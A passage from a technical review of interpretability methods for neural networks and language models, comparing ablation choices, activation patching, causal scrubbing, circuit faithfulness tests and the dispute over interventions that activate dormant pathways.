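In the second row, the output is always 1 because squaring removes the sign. The activation gives the model no information, but mean ablation still changes every output from 1 to 0, because the mean is 0, a value the activation never takes. In the third row, optimal ablation can replace x1 with a constant so low that it never exceeds x2, which correctly shows that x2 is enough. Resample ablation also correctly shows that a wrong value of x1 would spoil the prediction about half the time.

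### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson explain these differences by separating two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of information about x that later components needed. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which may make the model treat x as a different input, or may conflict with the outputs of other components and put the network in a state it never normally reaches.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has only two possible inputs and relies entirely on component A to tell them apart. Without A's information, a sensible prediction would be 50% for each label, which gives a cross-entropy loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the activation from the other input, the model assigns 100% probability to the wrong label, and the loss is infinite.

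Any replacement chosen independently of x deletes everything that A(x) contained. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all do this, so they differ only in how much they spoof. The optimal constant gives the smallest expected loss. To see why, let g(a) be the average loss when the constant a replaces A(x) for every input. The expected loss of a random replacement that is independent of the input is an average of g over the values the replacement can take. This average cannot be lower than the smallest value of g, which the optimal constant achieves by definition. For f = x1, g(a) is 1 + (3 − a)², which has a minimum of 1 at a = 3. Resampling averages g over values of a with mean 3 and variance 1, which gives 2.

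The proof doesn't cover counterfactual replacement, because an edited copy of x still contains information about x. Suppose the cases in the copied-column example come from two equally common groups, where X1 averages 2.2 in one and 3.8 in the other, with a variance of 0.36 within each. If the counterfactual is another case from the same group, the replacement value still depends on the group, so the loss under f = x1 is 0.72, less than the optimal constant's 1.

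Optimal ablation can reduce spoofing but does not always eliminate it. For f = x1 − x2 with identical columns, the output is always 0, but replacing x1 with any constant leaves x2 uncancelled, so the loss is at least 1. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports a similar effect in real language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. When Delisle and Tan ranked these directions in GPT-2 by zero ablation, on average 47 of the top 50 had no match in a separately trained autoencoder, compared with about 27 of a random 50.

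Delisle and Tan trace the high scores to a few unusually large activations, which put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single line. The autoencoder rebuilds that line from several directions whose parts outside the line appear to cancel. When they removed only those outside parts, they reproduced 88–100% of the increase in loss in four models. The high scores therefore seem to come mainly from breaking this cancellation.

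Training the network with dropout could also make zero a neutral value, because dropout sets random activations to zero and later layers learn to treat zero as missing information. Li and Janson object that this produces a different model. Dropout also favors spreading the same computation over many components, which makes each one look less important.

### The indirect-object task

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The correct next word is "John", the indirect object. They made the counterfactual prompts by replacing the names with random other names. They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs one at a time and measured the loss by KL divergence, which is zero when the new output probabilities match the original ones and grows the more they differ.

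| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

By their definition, spoofing accounts for about 89% of the median component's loss under zero ablation, 67% under mean ablation and 82% under resampling. If the later layers were linear and the loss were squared error, mean ablation would give the same loss as the optimal constant, and resampling would give twice that loss. The actual gaps are much larger, which suggests that GPT-2 responds to these replacements in a strongly nonlinear way, although KL divergence is itself nonlinear.

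The theorem guarantees low optimal losses whenever gradient descent finds a good constant, so they are not evidence that the method is better. The rank correlation is better evidence, provided that counterfactual replacement, which Li and Janson consider the best of the earlier methods because it changes little except the names, is a good benchmark. However, the average counterfactual loss is more than eight times the average optimal loss. The median component has nearly the same loss under both methods, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference.

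An optimal constant may also activate a route that the model does not normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely on complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many spare mechanisms. In the simple case in the third row of the earlier table, replacing x1 with a very low constant makes f = max(x1, x2) rely entirely on x2, and the result does not show which of the two the model was using before.

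### How the reference set changes the question

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, divides a head's output into its mean over a reference set and its deviation from that mean on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The reference set therefore determines what counts as information about the input.

In the two-group example, replacing x1 with the overall mean gives a loss of 1, which measures how much the model uses x1. Replacing it with each case's group mean gives a loss of 0.36, which measures how much the model uses the part of x1 that group membership doesn't predict. Replacing x1 in the lower group with the higher group's mean gives a loss of 2.92, mostly because that value is 1.6 above the lower group's own mean. A mean from a poorly matched reference set can therefore spoof the model as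 badly as zero does.

For the indirect-object task, a mean over similar sentences with other names preserves everything those sentences have in common, including that the next word should be a name, but removes the information about which name it should be. A mean over general text would remove much of both kinds of information.

How the mean is calculated also matters. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each token position, but only the longest prompts reach the last positions. If only one prompt reaches a position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, and replacing the activation changes nothing. They avoided this by pooling the later positions. They also left the first position alone, because it always contains the same padding token and so carries no information about the input.

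Zero and mean ablation give similar results in some models but not others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most involved in various grammatical tasks and compared the drops in accuracy under the two methods. The correlation was at least 0.988 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations were close to zero. It was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero. GPT-2 is the model in which researchers have studied the indirect-object task most closely.

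*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar agreement between zero and mean ablation in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the five heads most important for school mathematics problems reduced performance by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, while ablating five random heads reduced it by about 6%. In GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that the first MLP was the most important component for recalling facts with zero, mean and swapped values, though the size of the effects depended on the method.

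But a ranking of components that predicts the effects of one kind of ablation may not predict the effects of another. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested methods that use gradients to predict which components matter. Several did well when the test replaced activations with those from another input, but much worse when it replaced them with zeros.

### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Resample ablation is a special case in which the copied activation comes from a randomly chosen input. More often, researchers use two matched prompts, a clean one that produces the behaviour they are studying and a corrupted one that does not. For the indirect-object task, the corrupted prompt might swap the names so that the right answer is "Mary" instead of "John".

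*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the researcher can then patch in either direction. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the model stops answering "John", the component was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the model starts answering "John", the component was sufficient to restore the behaviour in that setting.

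The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose two heads each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| The model answers "John" if | Noising one head | Denoising one head |
|---|---|---|
| either head outputs 1 | no effect | restores the answer |
| both heads output 1 | loses the answer | no effect |

In the first row the heads are redundant, so noising them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, but denoising would find both. In a real network, later components may also offset the damage from noising a head. In the second row, denoising the heads one at a time would miss both, even though the behaviour depends on both.

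Patching suits any model whose inputs come in natural pairs. *reward-lens* (2026) applies it to reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. People have already compared pairs of responses, so the preferred and rejected responses can serve as the clean and corrupted inputs. The software uses zero ablation only when no contrasting pair is available.

How a researcher corrupts the run also affects what denoising finds. Earlier work tried to locate facts in GPT-2-XL by adding random noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restoring a few layers at a time. Li and Janson found that the noise did not remove all the information. The average probability of the correct answer was 30.6% on intact prompts, 12.3% with noise, and 8.7% when they replaced the subject with an optimal constant.

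The constant also distinguished more clearly between layers that mattered and layers that didn't. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The higher peak may partly come from the method, because Li and Janson chose the constants to make the restored runs work as well as possible, though they measured the results on separate prompts.

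### Testing a hypothesis by resampling

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, uses resampling to test a complete explanation of how a network does something. It argues that researchers should first decide what they mean by "this component doesn't matter". They usually mean that the component's activation carries no information relevant to the task on the current input. Replacing the activation with its value on a random other input tests this directly, because the new value has all the usual properties of the activation except its connection with the current input. If researchers meant that the rest of the network doesn't use the activation at all, they could test that by replacing it with an enormous number, but this would break almost any network.

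Redwood Research gives the example of a network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that activation A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, D combines A and B to check whether either condition is true, and C is irrelevant. If so, certain swaps should be harmless. When the input is (5, 6, 7), a researcher can replace A's activation with the one from the input (8, 0, 4), since the first number is greater than 3 in both. C's activation can come from any input.

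Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes all the activation swaps that a hypothesis permits. It starts at the output and works back through the network. At each activation, it picks a random input that matches the current one on whatever is important there under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the network's loss should stay about the same. The score is the percentage of performance recovered, where 100% is the loss of the original network and 0% is the loss when its outputs and the correct labels are randomly matched.

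The researchers applied the test to a two-layer transformer that had learned induction, the rule that if A was followed by B earlier in a text, B is likely to follow the next A. A common explanation of how two attention heads implement this rule recovered only 35% of the performance. When they expanded the explanation to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and added some other routes for information, it recovered 86%. For a small network that checks whether parentheses are balanced, their full explanation recovered 72%.

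These scores depend on what varies in the data. In the copied-column example, a researcher could claim that the hidden activation represents x2 when it represents x1. Causal scrubbing would test this claim by swapping in activations from cases with the same x2. Those cases also have the same x1, so the output would not change and the test would not reject the false claim. Redwood Research acknowledges this limitation for any two perfectly correlated features.

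Testing a wrong hypothesis by resampling can even improve the network's performance. Suppose the output includes the sum of two identical noise terms, each with variance 1, and the hypothesis is that both are irrelevant. Their sum has variance 4, but resampling them separately lowers it to 2, so the network makes smaller errors. The hypothesis then gets a better score because resampling removed a real correlation between the terms.

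A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote that they no longer knew how to interpret figures like 50%, and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. In a later review, one of the researchers still considered the score the most reasonable measure available, but thought its main contribution was showing how incomplete existing explanations were.

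### Faithful circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for a particular behaviour. It consists of components and sometimes edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full model's behaviour. To test this, researchers usually ablate everything outside the circuit, so the replacement value affects far more of the network than in a test of one component.

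*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in testing a circuit's faithfulness: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or edges, which replacement value to use, which token positions to change, whether to damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one, and whether to change the circuit or everything else. It compares seven published studies, no two of which made the same six choices.

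Miller and colleagues then retested a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads that earlier researchers identified by hand in GPT-2 small for the indirect-object task. The score is the circuit's margin for the correct name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the full model's margin. The original study reported 87%. Depending on the method, they got scores above 100%, meaning the circuit's margin was larger than the full model's, or below 0%, meaning the wrong name came out ahead.

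Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and a larger reference set for the mean gave higher ones. Scores were also much higher when percentages were calculated for each prompt and then averaged, rather than calculated from the average preferences. For example, suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 4 and 3. Averaging the preferences first gives 3.5/2.5, or 140%, while averaging the two percentages gives 200%. Individual prompts also varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can fail on many prompts and still have a good average.

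Miller and colleagues argue that none of these methods is the single correct way to find a model's circuit. Their example is a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew exactly, because a program called Tracr had compiled it from written code. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling therefore leaves that information intact and makes the edge seem unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it and makes the edge seem essential.

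Earlier researchers evaluated three automatic search methods based on resampling, using the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit instead, all three scored perfectly. They conclude that the choice of replacement is part of the definition of the task. A researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all should use zeros, and one who wants to know what determines which name it outputs should use means from similar sentences.

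Optimal constants also change how complete a circuit appears. On the indirect-object task, Li and Janson searched for the best circuits with 1,000 edges under each replacement method. When optimal constants replaced the activations outside the circuit, the loss was 32% lower than with counterfactual values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. They conclude that small circuits explain more of the model's behaviour than earlier tests suggested. But the constants are fitted to the same task, so they can supply any information its prompts have in common. In the extreme case where every prompt had the same answer, a constant could supply it, and an almost empty circuit would look faithful.

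### Circuits that are not specific to a task

A circuit can be faithful and necessary without being specific to its task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* provides statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves a behaviour, localizes it and contains no unnecessary parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) adds a comparison with other tasks. If a circuit is the mechanism for addition, ablating it should hurt addition more than ablating the circuit for answering science questions does.

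They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic, the indirect-object task and science questions. They used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to estimate the effect of patching each component without patching it. For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the top 10% of components. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. As a control, they ablated random sets with the same number and types of components.

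For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the random set, so the circuits passed the usual test of necessity. The specificity gap in the table is the percentage-point drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

| Parts of the circuit | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 0.7 | 5.4 |
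| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

At the level of heads and MLPs, ablating another task's circuit reduces performance on a task about as much as ablating the task's own circuit. The circuits overlap heavily: in Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs, which probably do general work that any task needs. Ablating only the components that distinguish one task from another isolated a mechanism only for addition, where accuracy fell by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

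Circuits made of neurons are much more specific, but they vary from one example to the next. The task's circuit covered a median of 4–5% of the neurons selected for an individual example, compared with 78–89% for heads and MLPs. The indirect-object task was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy.

In this study, the choice between zero and mean ablation made little difference. When Li and Subramani repeated the tests on heads and MLPs using means from corrupted prompts, the drops in accuracy correlated at 0.97 with the original drops, and the specificity gaps rose only to 1.6 and 6.9 points. The size of the units and the comparison with other tasks mattered much more. A developer who removed a circuit of heads and MLPs to disable one ability would probably damage several others, and a test on the target task alone would not reveal that damage.

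## When an intervention puts the network in a state it never reaches

Resample ablation and activation patching insert values that the network computed on another input. Those values may never occur together with the other activations from the current input, just as shuffling the sex column in a set of medical records can produce records of pregnant men. We may learn little from the network's response to such a combination about how it works on normal inputs.

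### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove with a small example that patching can produce an activation outside the range found for a class of inputs. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and its values for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge of the disc. A patch that takes the first number from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) produces (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

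If both points are drawn at random from the disc, about 9% of patches land outside it. If natural activations lie only on the disc's edge, almost every patch lands off the edge. Grant and colleagues show that boxes with sides parallel to the axes are the only convex shapes (those without dents or holes) that no such patch can leave. In a box, each number can take any value in its range regardless of the others. Correlated activations do not fill a box, and two identical ones, as in the copied-column example, lie on a line.

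To find out how often this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues examined three methods in language models of the Llama family. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input. Another method replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's approximate reconstruction of it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a patch to change one variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In its simplest form it has five steps:

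1. Collect pairs of inputs, a source and a target, that differ only in the variable.
2. Choose a random direction v of length 1 in the space of activations.
3. Run the target input, but change its activation to: target activation + (p_source − p_target) × v, where p is how far an activation lies along v.
4. Keep the network's weights fixed and adjust v by gradient descent until the output changes as if the variable had changed.
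5. On new pairs, measure how often the patch produces the expected answer. This is the interchange accuracy.

Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance to compare the altered activations with the natural ones they were supposed to imitate. This is roughly the smallest average distance that one set of points would have to move to match the other. For all three methods, the distance between altered and natural activations was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations, even though such patches often produce the expected answers. Grant and colleagues caution that this does not make the methods invalid, because some departures from the natural distribution have no effect.

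### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless when it has no effect on later layers. An MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 numbers, then multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. A patch can therefore move the activation any distance within a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions without changing anything downstream. A change can also be harmless if later layers depend only on the sign of a number and the patch changes only its size.

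A departure is pernicious when it activates a pathway that normal inputs never use, and the researcher then takes the result as evidence about normal operation. Grant and colleagues construct a case with an activation of four numbers, h1 to h4, and three units in the next layer:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the three units is positive. Classes A and B each have two natural activations. The mean-difference patch adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to a B activation to turn it into an A.

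| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to "A", and both create activations that never occur naturally. But one works through unit 1, which the network also uses for natural A inputs, while the other works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Someone who looked only at the answers could not tell the patches apart. The average of the two A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), gives a sum of 0, so the network would not classify it as an A.

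A patch may also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a class C and an extra signal from the context. Normally the network never answers "C" while this signal is below 1, but after the patch that activates unit 3, it answers "C" once the signal exceeds 0.75. A researcher who tested only weaker signals would conclude that the patch just turns B into A, and testing every context is impossible in a real model.

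Whether a departure from the network's normal states matters depends on the claim. If a developer only wants a way to make the network answer "A", unit 3 works as well as unit 1. But if the claim is that the network normally recognizes A by the direction in the patch, an answer that depends on unit 3 does not support that claim.

### The dormant-pathway dispute

Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had described a way for DAS to find such a pathway. Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

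h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 2h2 + h3

The signal travels through h3. Nothing reads h1, so it is disconnected. The unit h2 is dormant: it could affect the output, but it is always 0. Suppose a researcher patches activations from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1. Patching h3 changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching h1 alone has no effect, and neither does patching h2 alone, because h2 is 0 for both inputs.

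Patching along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 also changes the output to 5. The hidden units start at (1, 0, 1). The two inputs differ by 4 in h1, and the patch spreads this difference equally over h1 and h2, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces exactly the intended output because it uses the difference in the disconnected unit, h1, to change the dormant unit, h2, which can affect the output. The network never uses this route on its own.

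Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. To choose the right name, the model tracks which of the two names came first. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream, and heads in later layers read it. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, but an earlier study had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's internal activations and another in the residual stream. The table shows how much patching each direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name.

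| What the patch replaces | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when the part of it that cannot influence the output by itself is removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect without its disconnected part, which here means the part that three important later heads do not read. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the existence of such a direction reveals little about what the MLP learned.

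Interventions that put a network in a state it never normally reaches can give misleading results, and this problem is probably common. Suppose two components communicate through the residual stream and an unused MLP lies between them. The MLP reads the same stream, so its internal activations will usually vary along some direction with the information being sent. Some other direction in those activations will be able to push the MLP's output towards the signal that the later component reads. Intervening along a combination of the two directions can then change the model's output, which wrongly suggests that the model uses the MLP to carry the information. The same reasoning may explain why a small edit to one layer's weights can change a fact that the model recalls, even when that layer doesn't seem to store it.

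Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that natural activations usually vary partly in directions that later layers ignore, so a correct direction can have a disconnected part too. To show this, they applied the test to h3 in the three-unit network. When they removed h3's disconnected part, patching from 5 into 1 gave an output of only 1.8, so the test would reject the unit that carries the signal.

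In this calculation, Wu and colleagues did not rescale the remaining part of the direction to length 1, which patching along a direction normally requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 for both h3 and the misleading direction, because in a network with a single output only one direction remains once the disconnected part is removed. The example therefore cannot show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

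Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, though the model gets 91.6% of the prompts right. Their own applications of DAS reached around 85%, so they interpret 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, and that three components with an effect this large would reliably change the answer. Both points seem right. The direction does affect the model's preferences, but few researchers would claim a discovery from 4.2% accuracy.

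Another experiment, on factual recall, did produce high success rates in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way only has to produce one answer and probably would not work for other facts. This criticism does not apply to the indirect-object experiment, where Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and sentences.

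Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. One could say that the MLP contains two signals about name order that normally cancel, and that the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they think it unlikely that strong signals cancel almost exactly in every MLP between two communicating components.

### Planting hidden pathways

The dispute was hard to settle because nobody knew which successful patches in a real model worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created cases with a known answer by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

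Each planted unit reads the input x of a later MLP and computes

max(0, u·x − b)

where u is a fixed direction and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore exactly 0 on all these prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. If an intervention pushes x past the threshold, the unit becomes active and favours one of the answers or an unrelated word. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time and used four kinds of pathway:

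- Silent: new units write directly to the output.
- Hijack: the units drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed: they drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range: they drive 128 existing neurons but keep each within its normal range, so only the combination of values is unnatural.

Liu and Chen then ran 1,405,500 interventions on the residual stream across 928 configurations, including full patches, mean-difference patches and several versions of DAS. Whenever an intervention produced the expected answer, they could switch off the planted units and check whether the answer changed back. If it did, the intervention was a wrong-mechanism success.

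One obvious way to detect these cases is to measure how far the patched activation is from the nearest natural one. Liu and Chen scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nearest-neighbour distance never exceeded 0.62 on either task. On the pronoun task it scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

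Other distance measures were inconsistent. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction, scored between 0.28 and 0.82. The *reward-lens* software uses this distance to flag patches in reward models as pernicious if the activation is far from the natural ones and the effect is large, but a genuine patch can have both properties.

### Testing what happens downstream

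Liu and Chen's alternative, called Hidden-Pathway Contribution, examines the layers after the patch:

1. On normal prompts, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the final token, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
2. Run the patched model and note its answer.
3. Run it again, forcing each of these neurons to stay within its normal range for that answer.
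4. Measure how much of the preference for the answer disappears, and divide by the model's typical preference on normal prompts.

If the patch worked through normal activity, forcing the neurons into their normal ranges should change little. The first two columns of AUROC scores in the table cover the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, which push individual neurons out of their normal ranges. The last column gives the scores for a variant that first moves each layer's activations towards the 30 most similar natural ones.

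| Model and task | Nearest neighbour | Clamping | Clamping, in-range pathways | Variant, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, verbs | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verbs | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
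| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Clamping scores high partly because these pathways cause exactly the kind of activity that it removes. For the silent units, clamping is almost the same as switching the pathway off. Clamping mostly fails on the in-range pathways, which are a harder test. The variant helps on the Pythia models and on verbs in Qwen2.5-7B, but is close to chance on pronouns in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen regard this case as unsolved. Small differences in the table mean little, since rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware changed some scores by up to 0.21.

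DAS often found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, those pathways produced most of the effect in 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task. On the verb task, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. They also trained a restricted version that could not use the main directions of natural variation or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. It still succeeded on 8–26% of the pronoun examples, mostly through planted pathways. High interchange accuracy is therefore weak evidence about a model's normal mechanism if an easier hidden pathway exists.

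### Unmodified models

Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often it happens in ordinary models. Liu and Chen therefore ran the clamping test on the same four models without planted units, and added the indirect-object task for all but Pythia-1.4B. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than the model's typical preference on normal prompts. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model or task, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B.

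The restricted version of DAS produced 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B, none of them suspicious, when it excluded the original DAS direction and only one main direction of variation. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that models spread real information over many directions, so DAS can find a genuine signal even without the most obvious direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, under the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task were suspicious. All the suspicious successes came from patches at the final token and depended on normally active neurons that the patch had pushed outside their usual range.

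Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they cannot confirm that the model never uses such a mechanism. Clamping can also exaggerate the dependence if later layers react to it. The reassuring results are limited too, because in the models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes from pathways that push neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those from in-range pathways. The criterion also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a hidden pathway through attention.

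The low rates also leave the argument about MLPs unsettled. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had already expected fewer problems because no earlier component can bypass the patch at that token position. The prediction by Makelov and colleagues was about directions inside an MLP, which Liu and Chen did not test in unmodified models.

### What a successful patch establishes

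A successful patch shows that a particular change to an activation is enough to produce the expected answer on the inputs tested, but not that the model produces the answer that way on normal inputs. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) gives an example with steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In one Qwen and one Llama setting, the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change between the two tasks' activations. They produced 54% and 82% of the effect of patching all the remaining layers. Steering with a vector of natural size did very little, and replacing the activation at one layer with the natural one produced less than 2% of that effect.

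A claim about normal operation also needs evidence from normal runs. Makelov and colleagues showed that natural activations differ along their residual-stream direction according to which name came first, and that the attention heads known to send this information write to that direction. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most strongly affects where the later heads attend (identical directions would score 1, and unrelated ones about 0.03). Together with the patching results, this makes a good case that GPT-2 uses the direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream and confirming the result with checks like these.

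### Remedies that researchers have tested

One approach is to keep patched activations close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS for the distance between the patched activation and the average of natural activations with the same values of the variables. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a small artificial task, training with the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the patches worked better on classes that DAS had not seen.

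They point out that the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious departures and does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. An average of natural activations may not be natural, as the average A in their example shows. Liu and Chen's results are another reason for caution, because successes that came through the wrong mechanism were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

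Researchers have tried steering along the curve where natural activations lie instead of in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method designed to do this. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compared the two approaches on a model's predictions of numbers drawn from distributions with different averages. Straight-line steering produced predictions that did not match any of the intended distributions, while steering along the curve kept predictions much closer to the target.

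Liu and Chen instead penalized unnatural activity in the layers after the patch, but tested this only on GPT-2. With silent, hijack or distributed pathways on the pronoun task, the penalty lowered the success rate of DAS from 94–98% to 87–89%, but cut the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly 100% to under 5%. With the restricted version of DAS, the penalty made success less common, but 92–100% of the remaining successes relied mainly on planted pathways. Even with the penalty, a search's successes are poor evidence of a genuine representation if the search cannot use the model's real signal.

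## How other components respond to an ablation

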